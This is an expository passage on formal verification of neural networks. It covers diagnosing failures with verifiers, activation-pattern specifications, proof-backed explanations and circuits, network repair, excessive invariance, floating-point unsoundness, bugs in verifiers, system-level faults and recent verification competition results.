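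*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) tested certified models built with randomized smoothing, the noise-averaging method that Xin and colleagues later used for skin lesions. On CIFAR-10, these models had high error on cats and dogs and low error on cars and ships, whether or not predictions were required to be robust. This resembles the pattern under adversarial training. But cats and dogs are hard for ordinary models too, so the high error does not show how much certification reduced accuracy on them. Measuring that reduction requires subtracting each class's error under ordinary training, and the studies of interval-based training report only averages over all classes. Researchers could easily fill most of this gap, because measuring per-class accuracy on unaltered images does not require a verifier.

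## What does a violation reveal about why a model fails?

Like poor accuracy on cats, a counterexample often doesn't show a developer what to change. For example, a network classified a red traffic light as green after one pixel turned green. The network may react to green pixels anywhere in the picture or only in that spot, or the original photograph may already have been close to the boundary between the two classes. The counterexample fits all of these explanations. A useful explanation would let the developer predict which other inputs fail and make a change that removes the failure without causing new ones.

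A verifier works on the finished weights, so it cannot trace a failure to a cause in the training data, such as the ink marks in the photographs of skin lesions. But it can help show which inputs and which parts of the network the failure depends on.

### Mapping the failure

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a tiny network that makes a yes-or-no decision from two inputs:

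y = 1 − 0.1 · ReLU(a + 6b) − 0.1 · ReLU(a − 6b)

Suppose the model approves a loan when y is at least 0. The input a is a sensitive attribute that ranges from 0 to 8, and b is an ordinary attribute that may vary by up to 1 in either direction. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 0 scores 0.2 and gets the loan. A similar applicant with a = 8 and b = 1 scores −0.6 and is refused.

This counterexample changes both inputs, so it does not show which one causes the refusal. Changing b back to 0 leaves the score at −0.6, while changing a back to 4 raises it to 0, which is just enough for approval. A verifier can extend this test from single points to whole ranges by proving that the network approves everyone with a up to 4, for every permitted value of b. If b stays at 0, the limit rises to 5. The sensitive attribute, a, therefore causes the refusal, and b only changes the value of a at which refusals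 begin.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe two general tools for mapping where a model fails. The maximal safe radius, much the same as the critical ε that Bosman and colleagues computed, gives the distance to the nearest failure but not its direction. Backward analysis starts from an output, such as a refusal, and finds a set of inputs that provably lead to it.

Maps like these are most informative when each input has a meaning, as in the power grids whose worst cases lay near the edge of the permitted loads. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a study described in Pasareanu's *SafeDNN*, a talk on a NASA project about neural network safety, mapped an object detector's failures by scene instead. The researchers generated street scenes in a video game, so they knew the hour, the weather and the position and colour of every car. In one type of scene, three cars merge into the lane ahead while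 the rising sun shines towards the camera. The detector failed on 38.3% of these images. It failed on 83.4% of images with neutral weather, a time no later than 8 o'clock, a certain heading for one car and little red in another car's paint.

The early hour suggests that glare caused the failure. But the rule is statistical, so not every condition in it has to be a cause. The colour of one car seems unlikely to matter as much as the sun. The researchers could check whether the hour matters by rendering the same scene at 7 o'clock and at noon, with nothing else changed.

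### Patterns of active units

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) examine which ReLU units an image activates, because two images of the same digit can differ in many pixels and still activate many of the same units. To build a pattern for a digit, they run all training images of that digit through the network and count how often each unit is active. A unit is marked "on" if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and "off" if it is active for at most a share 1 − δ. The pattern does not constrain the other units.

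Suppose there are ten training images, and the first unit is active on all ten, the second on one and the third on six. With δ = 1, the pattern only requires the first unit to be active. With δ = 0.9, it also requires the second to be inactive. A lower δ therefore adds conditions, and fewer inputs meet them all.

The pattern then defines the input region. For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that every image that follows the pattern gets the label 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84%), whereas the usual small regions around training images contain none of them. Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1, they could construct images that followed any two patterns at once.

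This helps with diagnosis because it separates counterexamples that follow the pattern from those that don't. For one image of a 1, changes of up to 0.2 per pixel could produce the labels 0, 2 and 8. Marabou proved that no counterexample in this range follows the δ = 0.99 pattern, so each one must put at least one unit into a state that is rare for a 1. A developer can run the counterexample and list those units. But an unusual state could be a side effect of the failure, so the developer would also have to force the unit back to its usual state and see whether the correct label returns.

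Other counterexamples follow the normal pattern. For each of seven colour photographs with known counterexamples, Geng and colleagues checked one wrong label on a network with 2,568 ReLU units. With δ = 0.9 and changes of up to 0.012, Marabou ruled out the wrong label for six photographs. With changes ten times as large, it did so for only three. A counterexample can follow the normal pattern because a pattern records whether a unit is active but not how strongly. In the loan network, both units are on for the approved applicant with a = 4 and for the refused one with a = 8 and b = 1.

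Some of the proofs may also succeed only because the small region they cover contains no input that follows the strict pattern. At δ = 0.9, only 3% to 14% of the test images of each digit follow that digit's own pattern. Since the patterns come from the network itself, they can also include its mistakes. At δ = 0.99, the pattern for the digit 2 matches four test images of other digits.

### Rules from activations

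*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that the SafeDNN project uses to infer similar conditions. For many inputs, the tool records the values of the units in one layer and whether the output has some property, such as being a correct 5. It then trains a decision tree to predict the property from the units. Each path through the tree gives a rule, for example that the output is a correct 5 whenever one unit is on and another is off. The tool uses Marabou to try to prove the rule that fits the most training examples. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region the rule covers, if necessary to a single input, where the proof must succeed but is of little use.

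On a small digit classifier, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, and the rule matched 78% of the 5s in the test set. However, the rule limits the ten units of the last layer, one for each digit, so it nearly restates the classifier's answer. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer and could have revealed more, but in 20 minutes Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong labels and ran out of time on the other three.

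The same method can look for rules that predict errors. These would be more useful for diagnosis, but they generalise less well. On the digit classifier, the best such rule Gopinath and colleagues give covered half of the training errors but only 30% of the test errors. For CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, a rule for errors covered 8% of the test errors, and most of the images it flagged had been classified correctly. Errors may have less in common than correct answers do, as the Karenina hypothesis would suggest.

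### Explanations with a proof

Instead of looking at units, a developer can look for the input features that settle the answer. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define a formal explanation of a prediction as a set S of features such that, for every x′ in the input region,

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S ⟹ class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

If the features in S keep their values, no change to the others within the region can alter the prediction. For the approved loan applicant, the set containing only a is an explanation, but the set containing only b is not. The approval therefore provably depends on the sensitive attribute, which a fairness auditor would want to know.

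An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. Suppose a network approves an applicant when 2u + v + w is at least 2, where each input ranges from 0 to 1, and an applicant has 1 for all three. Fixing u at 1 guarantees approval, and so does fixing both v and w at 1, but fixing only v or only w does not. So {u} and {v, w} are both minimal explanations, and {u} is the minimum.

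The standard way to find a minimal explanation is to fix every feature, then try freeing them one at a time, leaving a feature free if the verifier can still prove the prediction. The result depends on the order, so freeing u first leads to {v, w}, while freeing v first can lead to {u}. Each check is as hard as ordinary verification, and the number of checks grows with the number of features, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out. That paper reduces the work by merging units that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that its explanations also hold for the original.

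Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels at once. They use linear bounds to calculate the most each pixel could contribute to a change of label, and free a group only if these contributions add up to too little to change it. They consider the pixels' combined effect because pixels that are harmless individually can change the label together. In the example, freeing both u and v can change the label, although freeing either one alone cannot.

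On two classifiers of handwritten digits, the full method's explanations used an average of 114 and 224 of the 784 pixels, compared with 160 and 280 for VeriX+, the best earlier method. It took about 34 and 14 seconds per image. The paper says its explanations are consistently smaller, but on one of the two traffic-sign networks they were slightly larger (333 features against 313).

These explanations depend heavily on the region, which in the digit experiments let the free pixels vary by only 0.05. If the network is robust throughout such a region, the empty set is an explanation, because no pixel needs to stay fixed. A set of 114 pixels therefore does not explain why the network recognises a 7. Every counterexample in the region must change at least one of those pixels, so the set locates the weakness, but it does not explain why the network is sensitive there. Several minimal sets can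 be equally valid, so pixels outside any one set may still matter.

### Circuits

Some researchers try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small part of it that produces a particular behaviour. The usual method removes components one by one, often by setting their outputs to zero, and leaves each one out if the final output barely changes on some sample inputs. A circuit that matches the network on the samples may still behave differently on nearby inputs.

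In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with a proof. Their method removes a component only after the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proves that the circuit's outputs stay within a set tolerance of the full network's throughout small regions around three test inputs. The verifier compares the two by self-composition. The table compares the resulting circuits with those from sampling. The components are single units in the digit network and filters (groups of units that detect the same feature across an image) in the others.

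| Network | Components | Kept by sampling | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the regions | Kept with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

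All the circuits built with proofs hold throughout the regions, by construction, and they are only slightly larger than those built by sampling. However, sampling took less than a second, and it was a weak baseline because it compared the circuit with the network on only the three unaltered inputs. A search that also tried altered copies, or ran an adversarial attack on the circuit after each removal, would probably have found many of the disagreements.

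Setting the rest of the network to zero is also artificial, since those zeros may never occur in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer another guarantee, that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance when the removed components take any values that inputs in the region can produce. Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed this test. For the photographs, the circuits that came with a proof kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplified the network.

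Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several degrees of minimality, because a search that removes components one at a time can stop too early. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x with three separate components. Removing any one of them changes the output, so the search stops with all three. But if the first two are removed together, the output is still x. They prove that the search cannot stop too early if the two guarantees meet certain conditions.

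A circuit's faithfulness depends on the tolerance and the region. For the classifiers, the main experiment limits only the difference in the true label's score, to 2 for digits and photographs and to 5 for traffic signs. A circuit could meet this limit and still predict a different class. Larger regions make the circuits less useful as explanations. When the permitted pixel change for digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 16 to 29 of the 31 units.

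The experiments also used only inputs that the networks handled well, so they did not diagnose any failures. The closest they came was with a picture of a bird, altered mostly in its lower part. The circuit with a proof contained a first-layer filter that responded strongly to that area, and the sampled circuit did not. Hadad and colleagues suggest that this filter may help to keep the output stable. Removing the filter from the full network and attacking the result would be a good test of that idea.

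### Repairing the network

A diagnosis is more convincing if changing the part it identifies removes the failure. Retraining is a poor test because, as Pasareanu notes, it can produce a network very different from the original. SafeDNN's repair tool, NNrepair, changes only a few weights. In Pasareanu's example, a tiny network labels the input (1.5, 2.0) as 1 instead of 0. On every input that the network correctly labels 0, one unit in the second layer is off and its neighbour is on, but on the failing input both are on. The tool identifies a weight leading to the unit that should be off, and a constraint solver changes it from −1.5 to −1.9. This switches the unit off for that input, and the inputs that were already correct keep their patterns and labels. The example checks the repair on only a handful of inputs.

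*DeepProv* (2025) reports repairs to larger networks, guided by a graph of their internal activity. Changing one layer raised accuracy on attacked inputs by up to 77%, with little loss on ordinary ones. This improvement was measured by running attacks rather than by formal proof, and repairs made against one attack protected only partly against others.

Ma and colleagues prove that their repair works for a whole region of inputs. For each person the network treats unfairly, they define a group of everyone who differs from that person only in sensitive attributes, or also slightly in other ways. Gradient descent first narrows the interval bounds on the last hidden layer for each group. A mixed-integer program then adjusts the final layer until everyone in the group provably gets the same decision. The proof covers only the groups used for the repair, but fairness also improved more broadly.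 Relative to the original network, it improved by an average of 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% on the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method.

This method provides a proof that its repair holds over a region of inputs, and it does not need to identify which units caused the unfairness. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier methods that start by locating those units have no such guarantee and may fail even on the pairs of people used for the repair.

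A proof of fairness also does not rule out new errors. In the loan network, suppose an engineer halves both output weights from 0.1 to 0.05. The two ReLU units never add up to more than 16 in the original region, so y is now at least 0.2 and the network approves everyone there. The original network refused all applicants with b = 2, who lie outside that region, whatever their sensitive attribute. Those refusals were already fair in this sense and may have been correct, but the repaired network approves all of these applicants.

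To limit such damage, Ma and colleagues include the ordinary classification loss on a small set of training data, but that does not guarantee that other decisions stay the same. After proving that the violation is gone, a developer could use differential verification to try to prove that the original and repaired networks agree on a chosen region where the original worked well. This method would be well suited to repairs that change only a few weights.

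## What can a verified model still get wrong?

A proof applies to one property on one input region, and it treats the network as a mathematical function. A verified network can still fail if people chose the wrong property or region, if the computer rounds its numbers, if the verifier has a bug, or if another part of the system sends it bad data.

### Robust answers to changed digits

Local robustness rests on the assumption that a small change doesn't alter what an image shows. If the permitted change is too large, the assumption is false, and a network can satisfy the property only by keeping the same label when the correct label changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They studied it on handwritten digits, the only images on which models of the time were robust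 to large changes.

For each of 100 test digits, their program looked for the closest image of a different digit (allowing small shifts and rotations) and changed the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The table gives the share of altered digits that at least 70% of these people gave the same new label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

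| Largest change to a pixel | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The group then tested a published classifier that was proven to give the correct label for 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it kept the original label 96 times but agreed with the judges only 63 times (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was correct, but it was for the wrong property. The property was also wrong for the classifier that met the semantic property by giving every label the same probability.

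These figures imply a limit that is not in the paper. If 88% of digits can turn into another digit within a distance of 0.4, a classifier that always gave the same labels as people would fail the robustness check on at least those digits. Its proved share could be at most 12%, so a share of 87% is a sign of a fault. At 0.3, the limit is about 74%. That limit comes from a small sample, but the best certified digit model at 0.3 in Mao and colleagues' 2025 benchmark is far above it, with a proved share of 93.95%. The model's label almost certainly stays the same after some changes that would make people see a different digit.

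More robustness made the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to resist increasingly large changes, and the networks trained for larger changes agreed less often with the judges about digits that had truly changed. For changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the judges on 33% of these digits, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. A network trained for changes of 0.2 also did worse than an ordinary one on larger changes, of 0.3 or more.

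A simplified version of the group's mathematical model shows how such networks can still score well on ordinary test digits. Let the true class be +1 or −1, and let an input have two features. The first is always half the true class, so it is 0.5 or −0.5. The second is 1 or −1, and in the tidy data that researchers collect, it matches the class 95% of the time. A classifier that looks only at the second feature is 95% accurate on that data, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. But a change of 0.6 to the first feature flips the true class without changing the classifier's answer. In the wider world, the second feature might match the class only 50.5% of the time, which would make the classifier nearly useless.

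Digits seem to have features of this kind. In this dataset, the number of bright pixels in an image is a fairly good sign of an 8, though it should have little to do with which digit the image shows. The count is also stable, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white and a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across the halfway mark.

One remedy is to train the network on shifted and rotated digits as well, so that it cannot rely on such accidents. Tramèr and colleagues found that this improved agreement with the judges, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. A better distance measure would also help, but constructing a perfect one is as hard as classifying the digits. If every image of a 3 were closer to every other 3 than to any other digit, and likewise for the other digits, a program could classify an image by finding the nearest labelled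 example.

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller region. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. The usual radii of 2/255 and 8/255 are well below that, so the property is probably sound at those sizes. Training for small radii may still have side effects, since even digit classifiers trained for changes below 0.1 were more prone to excessive invariance than ordinary ones.

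### Inputs outside the verified regions

Smaller regions also contain fewer of the inputs a network will receive. Geng and colleagues found that the usual regions around training digits contain none of the test digits. If two people write the same 1, but one writes it a pixel further to the right, some pixels are black in one image and white in the other, so the largest difference is close to the full range of pixel values, which is 1. Yet in one of the group's examples, a change of 0.2 was enough to make a network classify a training image of a 1 as an 8. Any region a verifier could prove around that image must therefore be smaller than 0.2, which is too small to include the second person's 1.

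Verified regions can be useful even if they don't serve as a map of safe inputs. If a verifier proves robustness around 64% of a random set of test images, it should also do so around roughly 64% of new images from the same source. When there is time, an operator can also run the verifier on each new image to try to prove that the model's answer is stable, though this would not show that the answer is right. Neither use helps with images from a different source, such as a new camera.

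Larger regions, such as those Geng and colleagues define by activation patterns, would help more. At their setting of 0.99, the patterns for the ten digits match between 71% and 84% of each digit's test images, or 78% overall. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that constrain as few units as the proof allows, which could make the regions larger still. But these regions depend on the network's behaviour, so an input that triggers unusual behaviour tends to fall outside them.

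A proof of a global property covers every input, including ones unlike any in the data. For example, it can show that a valuation model never lowers its estimate for extra floor area, whatever the flat. But few requirements on images can be stated as global properties. The global version of robustness that Athavale and colleagues proposed applies only where the network is confident, and a network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

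For images, researchers can instead describe the region with a generative model, a second network that produces images. Suppose a generator takes a clear photograph and a number z, and returns the same scene with more fog as z increases. The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and tries to prove that the label stays the same for every z in a range. A region of small pixel changes would not include the foggy images, because fog can change every pixel by a large amount. The generator's region also has only one dimension, while the usual region has one for each pixel.

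*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) applies this idea to slanted digits and foggy CIFAR-10 photographs. It widens the range of z in steps of 0.02 until the verifier can no longer find a proof within 20 minutes. Generators often contain smooth S-shaped units instead of ReLUs, so the method starts with straight-line bounds on these curves and tightens them where they cause false alarms. Tightening the bounds let the method verify larger ranges of z than it could without tightening.

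Such a proof covers only fog that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to real fog that looks different. A generator trained on too little data would make the proof misleading about what the classifier can handle. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also reused generators learned on one dataset to train classifiers on others, which suggests that generators can carry over to some extent. The range of z also needs care, because thick enough fog hides the object, and a classifier that still gave a confident label would be excessively invariant.

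### Rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers usually store each number in a network in 32 bits or fewer and round after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format does not have enough digits for 2²⁴ + 1. The same sum in a different order, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, gives 1. The files that developers use to exchange networks generally do not fix the order of operations, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

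A property proved over the real numbers can fail in floating-point arithmetic because of rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. Over the real numbers, SoftSign always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, and the denominator is rounded up enough to lower the result.

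Such failures are not rare. Manino and colleagues wrote down 58 properties of standard mathematical functions, such as the logarithm undoing the exponential, and checked them by trying every possible 32-bit input. Only 42 held, and of 57 similar properties of the functions used as units in networks, 44 held.

It is harder to tell how often rounding matters for a whole network. The group translated 208 properties with known violations from a verification competition into C programs, and 206 were still violated. So rounding seldom removes a violation, but this result does not show how often it creates one where a verifier has proved there is none. A new violation should be unlikely when the correct class leads by a wide margin everywhere in the region, and more likely when the lead is tiny. Attackers can raise the risk by looking for the inputs or networks where rounding matters most. *No Soundness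 in the Real World* showed that all the verifiers it tested were unsound for deployed networks.

One solution is to verify the program itself with software verifiers, which already reason about exact computer arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of C code with known answers, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per case. On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no definite answer in the rest.

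Results varied widely between tools and between categories. CBMC solved the most cases, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that did not exist. ESBMC solved 162 and made no errors. PeSCo reported ten faulty programs as safe, which is the most dangerous kind of error. The tools did best on single layers of a network, where they were right in 42% of cases on average, compared with less than 10% in every category of complete networks. In one of these complete-network categories, ESBMC solved only 16 of 108 cases, mostly on networks with four units per layer.

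Benchmark cases with known answers have helped developers find errors in their verification tools. After the group published an earlier version of its benchmark, the number of wrong answers from ESBMC fell from 295 to zero. Many of the errors came from a faulty algorithm that was unrelated to neural networks and had gone unnoticed for years. Progress since then has been uneven, as ESBMC solved 231 cases with ten errors in 2025 and 114 with none in 2026.

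For now, developers must choose between verifying large networks in idealised arithmetic and verifying very small ones exactly. One sensible compromise is to prove that the property holds with a margin, then show separately that rounding errors in the deployed program are smaller than that margin. Another is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to limit.

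### False verdicts

A verifier is also a program, so it can have bugs that lead it to report a false proof. This is much worse than a loose upper bound like the 3,820 units for the power network, which is true but not useful. A false proof is also hard to notice. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on that input, but unless someone finds a counterexample, there is usually nothing to check a reported proof against.

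At the annual verification competition in 2023, the Marabou team reported proofs for every case in a set of vision transformers (a type of image network), and no other team found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) reports that the competition settles some disagreements by majority vote and treats a property as true if no tool finds a valid counterexample.

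Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with hidden counterexamples. For each network, they drew random inputs with random labels and, for some of these inputs, picked a secret point near the edge of the surrounding region. They trained the network to mislabel each secret point by a very small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. Any verifier that reports a proof for a region containing one of these counterexamples must be wrong.

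Troxell and colleagues did the reverse and built 225 cases in which the property should hold. One of their methods starts with the function

t + ReLU(−1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1),

which equals t for every x between −1 and 1. Whatever network comes next receives the same number throughout the region, so its answer cannot change, however large and complicated it is. A person can see this at once, but a verifier might not. Another method pairs up ReLU units so that at least one in each pair is always on. A verifier that treats the units separately will allow both to be off.

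The table combines the results. Its counts of false proofs are calculated from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report. Where they ran a tool in two modes, the table shows the worse result.

| Verifier | False proofs, 206 hidden counterexamples | Correct proofs, 225 robust cases | False violations, 225 robust cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 10 | 193 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | 188 | 2 |
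| Marabou | 29 (2023 version), 0 (2024 version) | 122 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| nnenum | not tested | 102 | 1 |

The false proofs from alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in a library that both tools used to handle average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The library computed bounds as if the windows never overlapped, so when they did, the bounds were wrong and it gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Both tools would have given the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among tools is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has found the exact cause of Marabou's false proofs, although its developers suspect its connection to an outside solver.

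All these errors involved less common components. Of the 206 hidden counterexamples, 137 were in plain ReLU networks, and none of these led to a false proof. That is only partly reassuring, because a tool that runs out of time cannot give a false proof. On comparable regions without a planted counterexample, alpha-beta-CROWN proved at most about half of the cases for these networks.

Troxell and colleagues also found a bug that produced false proofs. They found it by testing regions slightly larger than the network could tolerate. A classifier fails if any wrong class can win, so a verifier has to rule out each one. Under certain settings, one popular tool kept only the result for the last class on its list. If "lorry" was last and could not win, the tool reported a proof even if "dog" could win. Its developers have fixed this bug too.

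The false violations are less serious and mostly come from rounding. They tended to occur when the region extended to 99.9% of the distance to the nearest counterexample. The paper describes all 225 answers as mathematically proved, but this is too strong for a minority of them. For 31 cases, the group calculated the distance with the same kind of solver that some verifiers use. For 22 others, its only check was a search from 50 starting points that found no counterexample.

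### Proofs that others can check

Benchmarks can reveal bugs in a verifier, but they cannot show that a particular proof is correct. For that, the verifier has to produce a record that a separate, simpler program can check. For the earlier property that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, the record could be a single instruction to add the upper edges of the two triangle relaxations. Anyone can confirm that the sum is 1 without knowing how the verifier found the proof. If the verifier had to split the problem, the record would need such an instruction for each part, and the checker would also have to confirm that the parts cover the whole region.

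Finding a proof may require a long search, but a short program can check one using only arithmetic with exact fractions. Such a checker would have caught the bug with the list of classes, because the record would have contained no proof for "dog". It would have caught the pooling bug only if it worked out the network's constraints from the original file, because relying on the same library would have repeated the mistake.

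Zhou and colleagues note that verifiers with checkable proofs have existed since 2022, but that the method is tied to one verifier and cannot test most others. Splitting a problem into thousands of parts also makes the proof long. The software verification competition already penalises answers without a valid proof, but Manino and colleagues point out that its checkers are complex verifiers and can be wrong. Even so, checkable proofs seem the best remedy for false verdicts, because people would have to trust only a small proof checker.

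### The rest of the system

A network is usually one part of a larger system, and verifying the network does not rule out faults in the other parts. Suppose a sensor fault makes a nearby aircraft appear to be 60,000 feet away and slow. A collision-avoidance network that receives these readings may advise "clear of conflict", the output its verified property encourages for a distant intruder. The aircraft may then collide even though the network satisfies the property.

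Faults often arise where two parts of a system meet. Manino and colleagues describe two accidents that began when software converted numbers from one type to another. One destroyed a rocket at a cost of $370 million, and the other involved a faulty air-defence missile and led to the deaths of military personnel. Neither involved a neural network, but networks need such conversions too, for example when a program rescales sensor readings before passing them to the network.

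A model can also fail through a series of decisions that each satisfy the verified property. For example, a boiler controller proven never to raise the water temperature by more than 1 °C per step could still take it from 50 °C past a limit of 60 °C in eleven steps. The robot that turned right and then left forever had the same kind of fault, since each turn was harmless by itself. To rule this out, engineers have to verify the network together with a model of what it controls, over many steps. Any looseness in the bounds can grow with each step.

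Engineers can also verify a system part by part. They state what each part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, then check that every guarantee meets the next part's assumptions. While the system is running, a few lines of code can test whether the inputs are inside the verified region and switch to a simpler backup if they are not. This works well for a network that receives five numbers but is much harder for one that receives camera images, because no short program can check whether an image is of the kind the proof assumed. The code also can't detect a plausible but false sensor reading.

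## Can large networks and language models be checked this way?

Most of the proofs described so far concern networks with at most about ten million weights. Hu and colleagues certified image models with more than a billion, but only by designing them to limit how much a change in the input can alter the output. Today's language models have billions of weights and no such limit. Their inputs are also words, and pixel distance can't describe the ways a user can change them.

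### What verifiers can solve now

The annual competition for verifiers is the best public record of what they can do. Researchers submit problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that alpha-beta-CROWN won with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 problems undecided. The higher total does not measure progress, because the main track had grown from 16 groups of problems to 24.

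The table shows the winner's 2026 results on some of these groups.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power grids | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
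| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier settled all 18 problems for VGG16 but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel vary, which makes the input region very small. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, the proposers removed images that a quick method could verify, so the solved shares cover only the harder problems.

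Ladner and colleagues also tested SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting the problem. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The winner was therefore mainly better at proving true properties on these problems.

Many of the properties go beyond local robustness. Some require a learned database index to stay within a permitted error, or a controller to keep a simulated drone stable. The new version of the specification language also allowed 50 monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a violation in every one.

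*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extended another verifier to video classifiers and graph neural networks, and to fairness properties and changes to a network's weights. In one test, every weight in one layer of a digit classifier could shift by up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. The tool proved that the label stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved this for 13.

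For networks too large for a proof, NNV3 has a statistical mode. It runs the network on random inputs from the region and uses the results to set limits that should contain the output for a stated share of new random inputs. This takes little more time than running the network, whatever its architecture. But like other random sampling, it gives no guarantee against an attacker.

Readers of the competition's tables can mistake statistical answers for proofs. SobolBox, for example, samples a network, searches for its extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. In 2025, the competition credited it with 1,122 proved properties, more than the 1,074 it credited to PyRAT, which computes true bounds. The organisers penalised 55 of SobolBox's answers. The penalties rose to 437 in a recount that accepted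 counterexamples that missed a limit by up to a millionth.

A larger network can also make it harder to tell whether robustness has improved. One of the 2026 groups uses networks from certified training. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255, one network has 83.54% ordinary accuracy and a proved share of 66.04%, better on both measures than any of the results from Kaulen and colleagues, De Palma or AD-CERT. A wider version is more accurate, at 85.37%, but its proved share is only 60.28%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 6.58% of the images for the first network and 14.33% for the wider one. The true robust share is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

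### Running out of memory

Memory is a limit as well as time. A verifier stores the network's weights and tables of coefficients that link the quantity it is bounding to the values in each layer. All of this normally has to fit in the memory of one graphics processor. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter language model alone would take up 280 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, while the graphics processors in the 2026 competition had 24 gigabytes or less.

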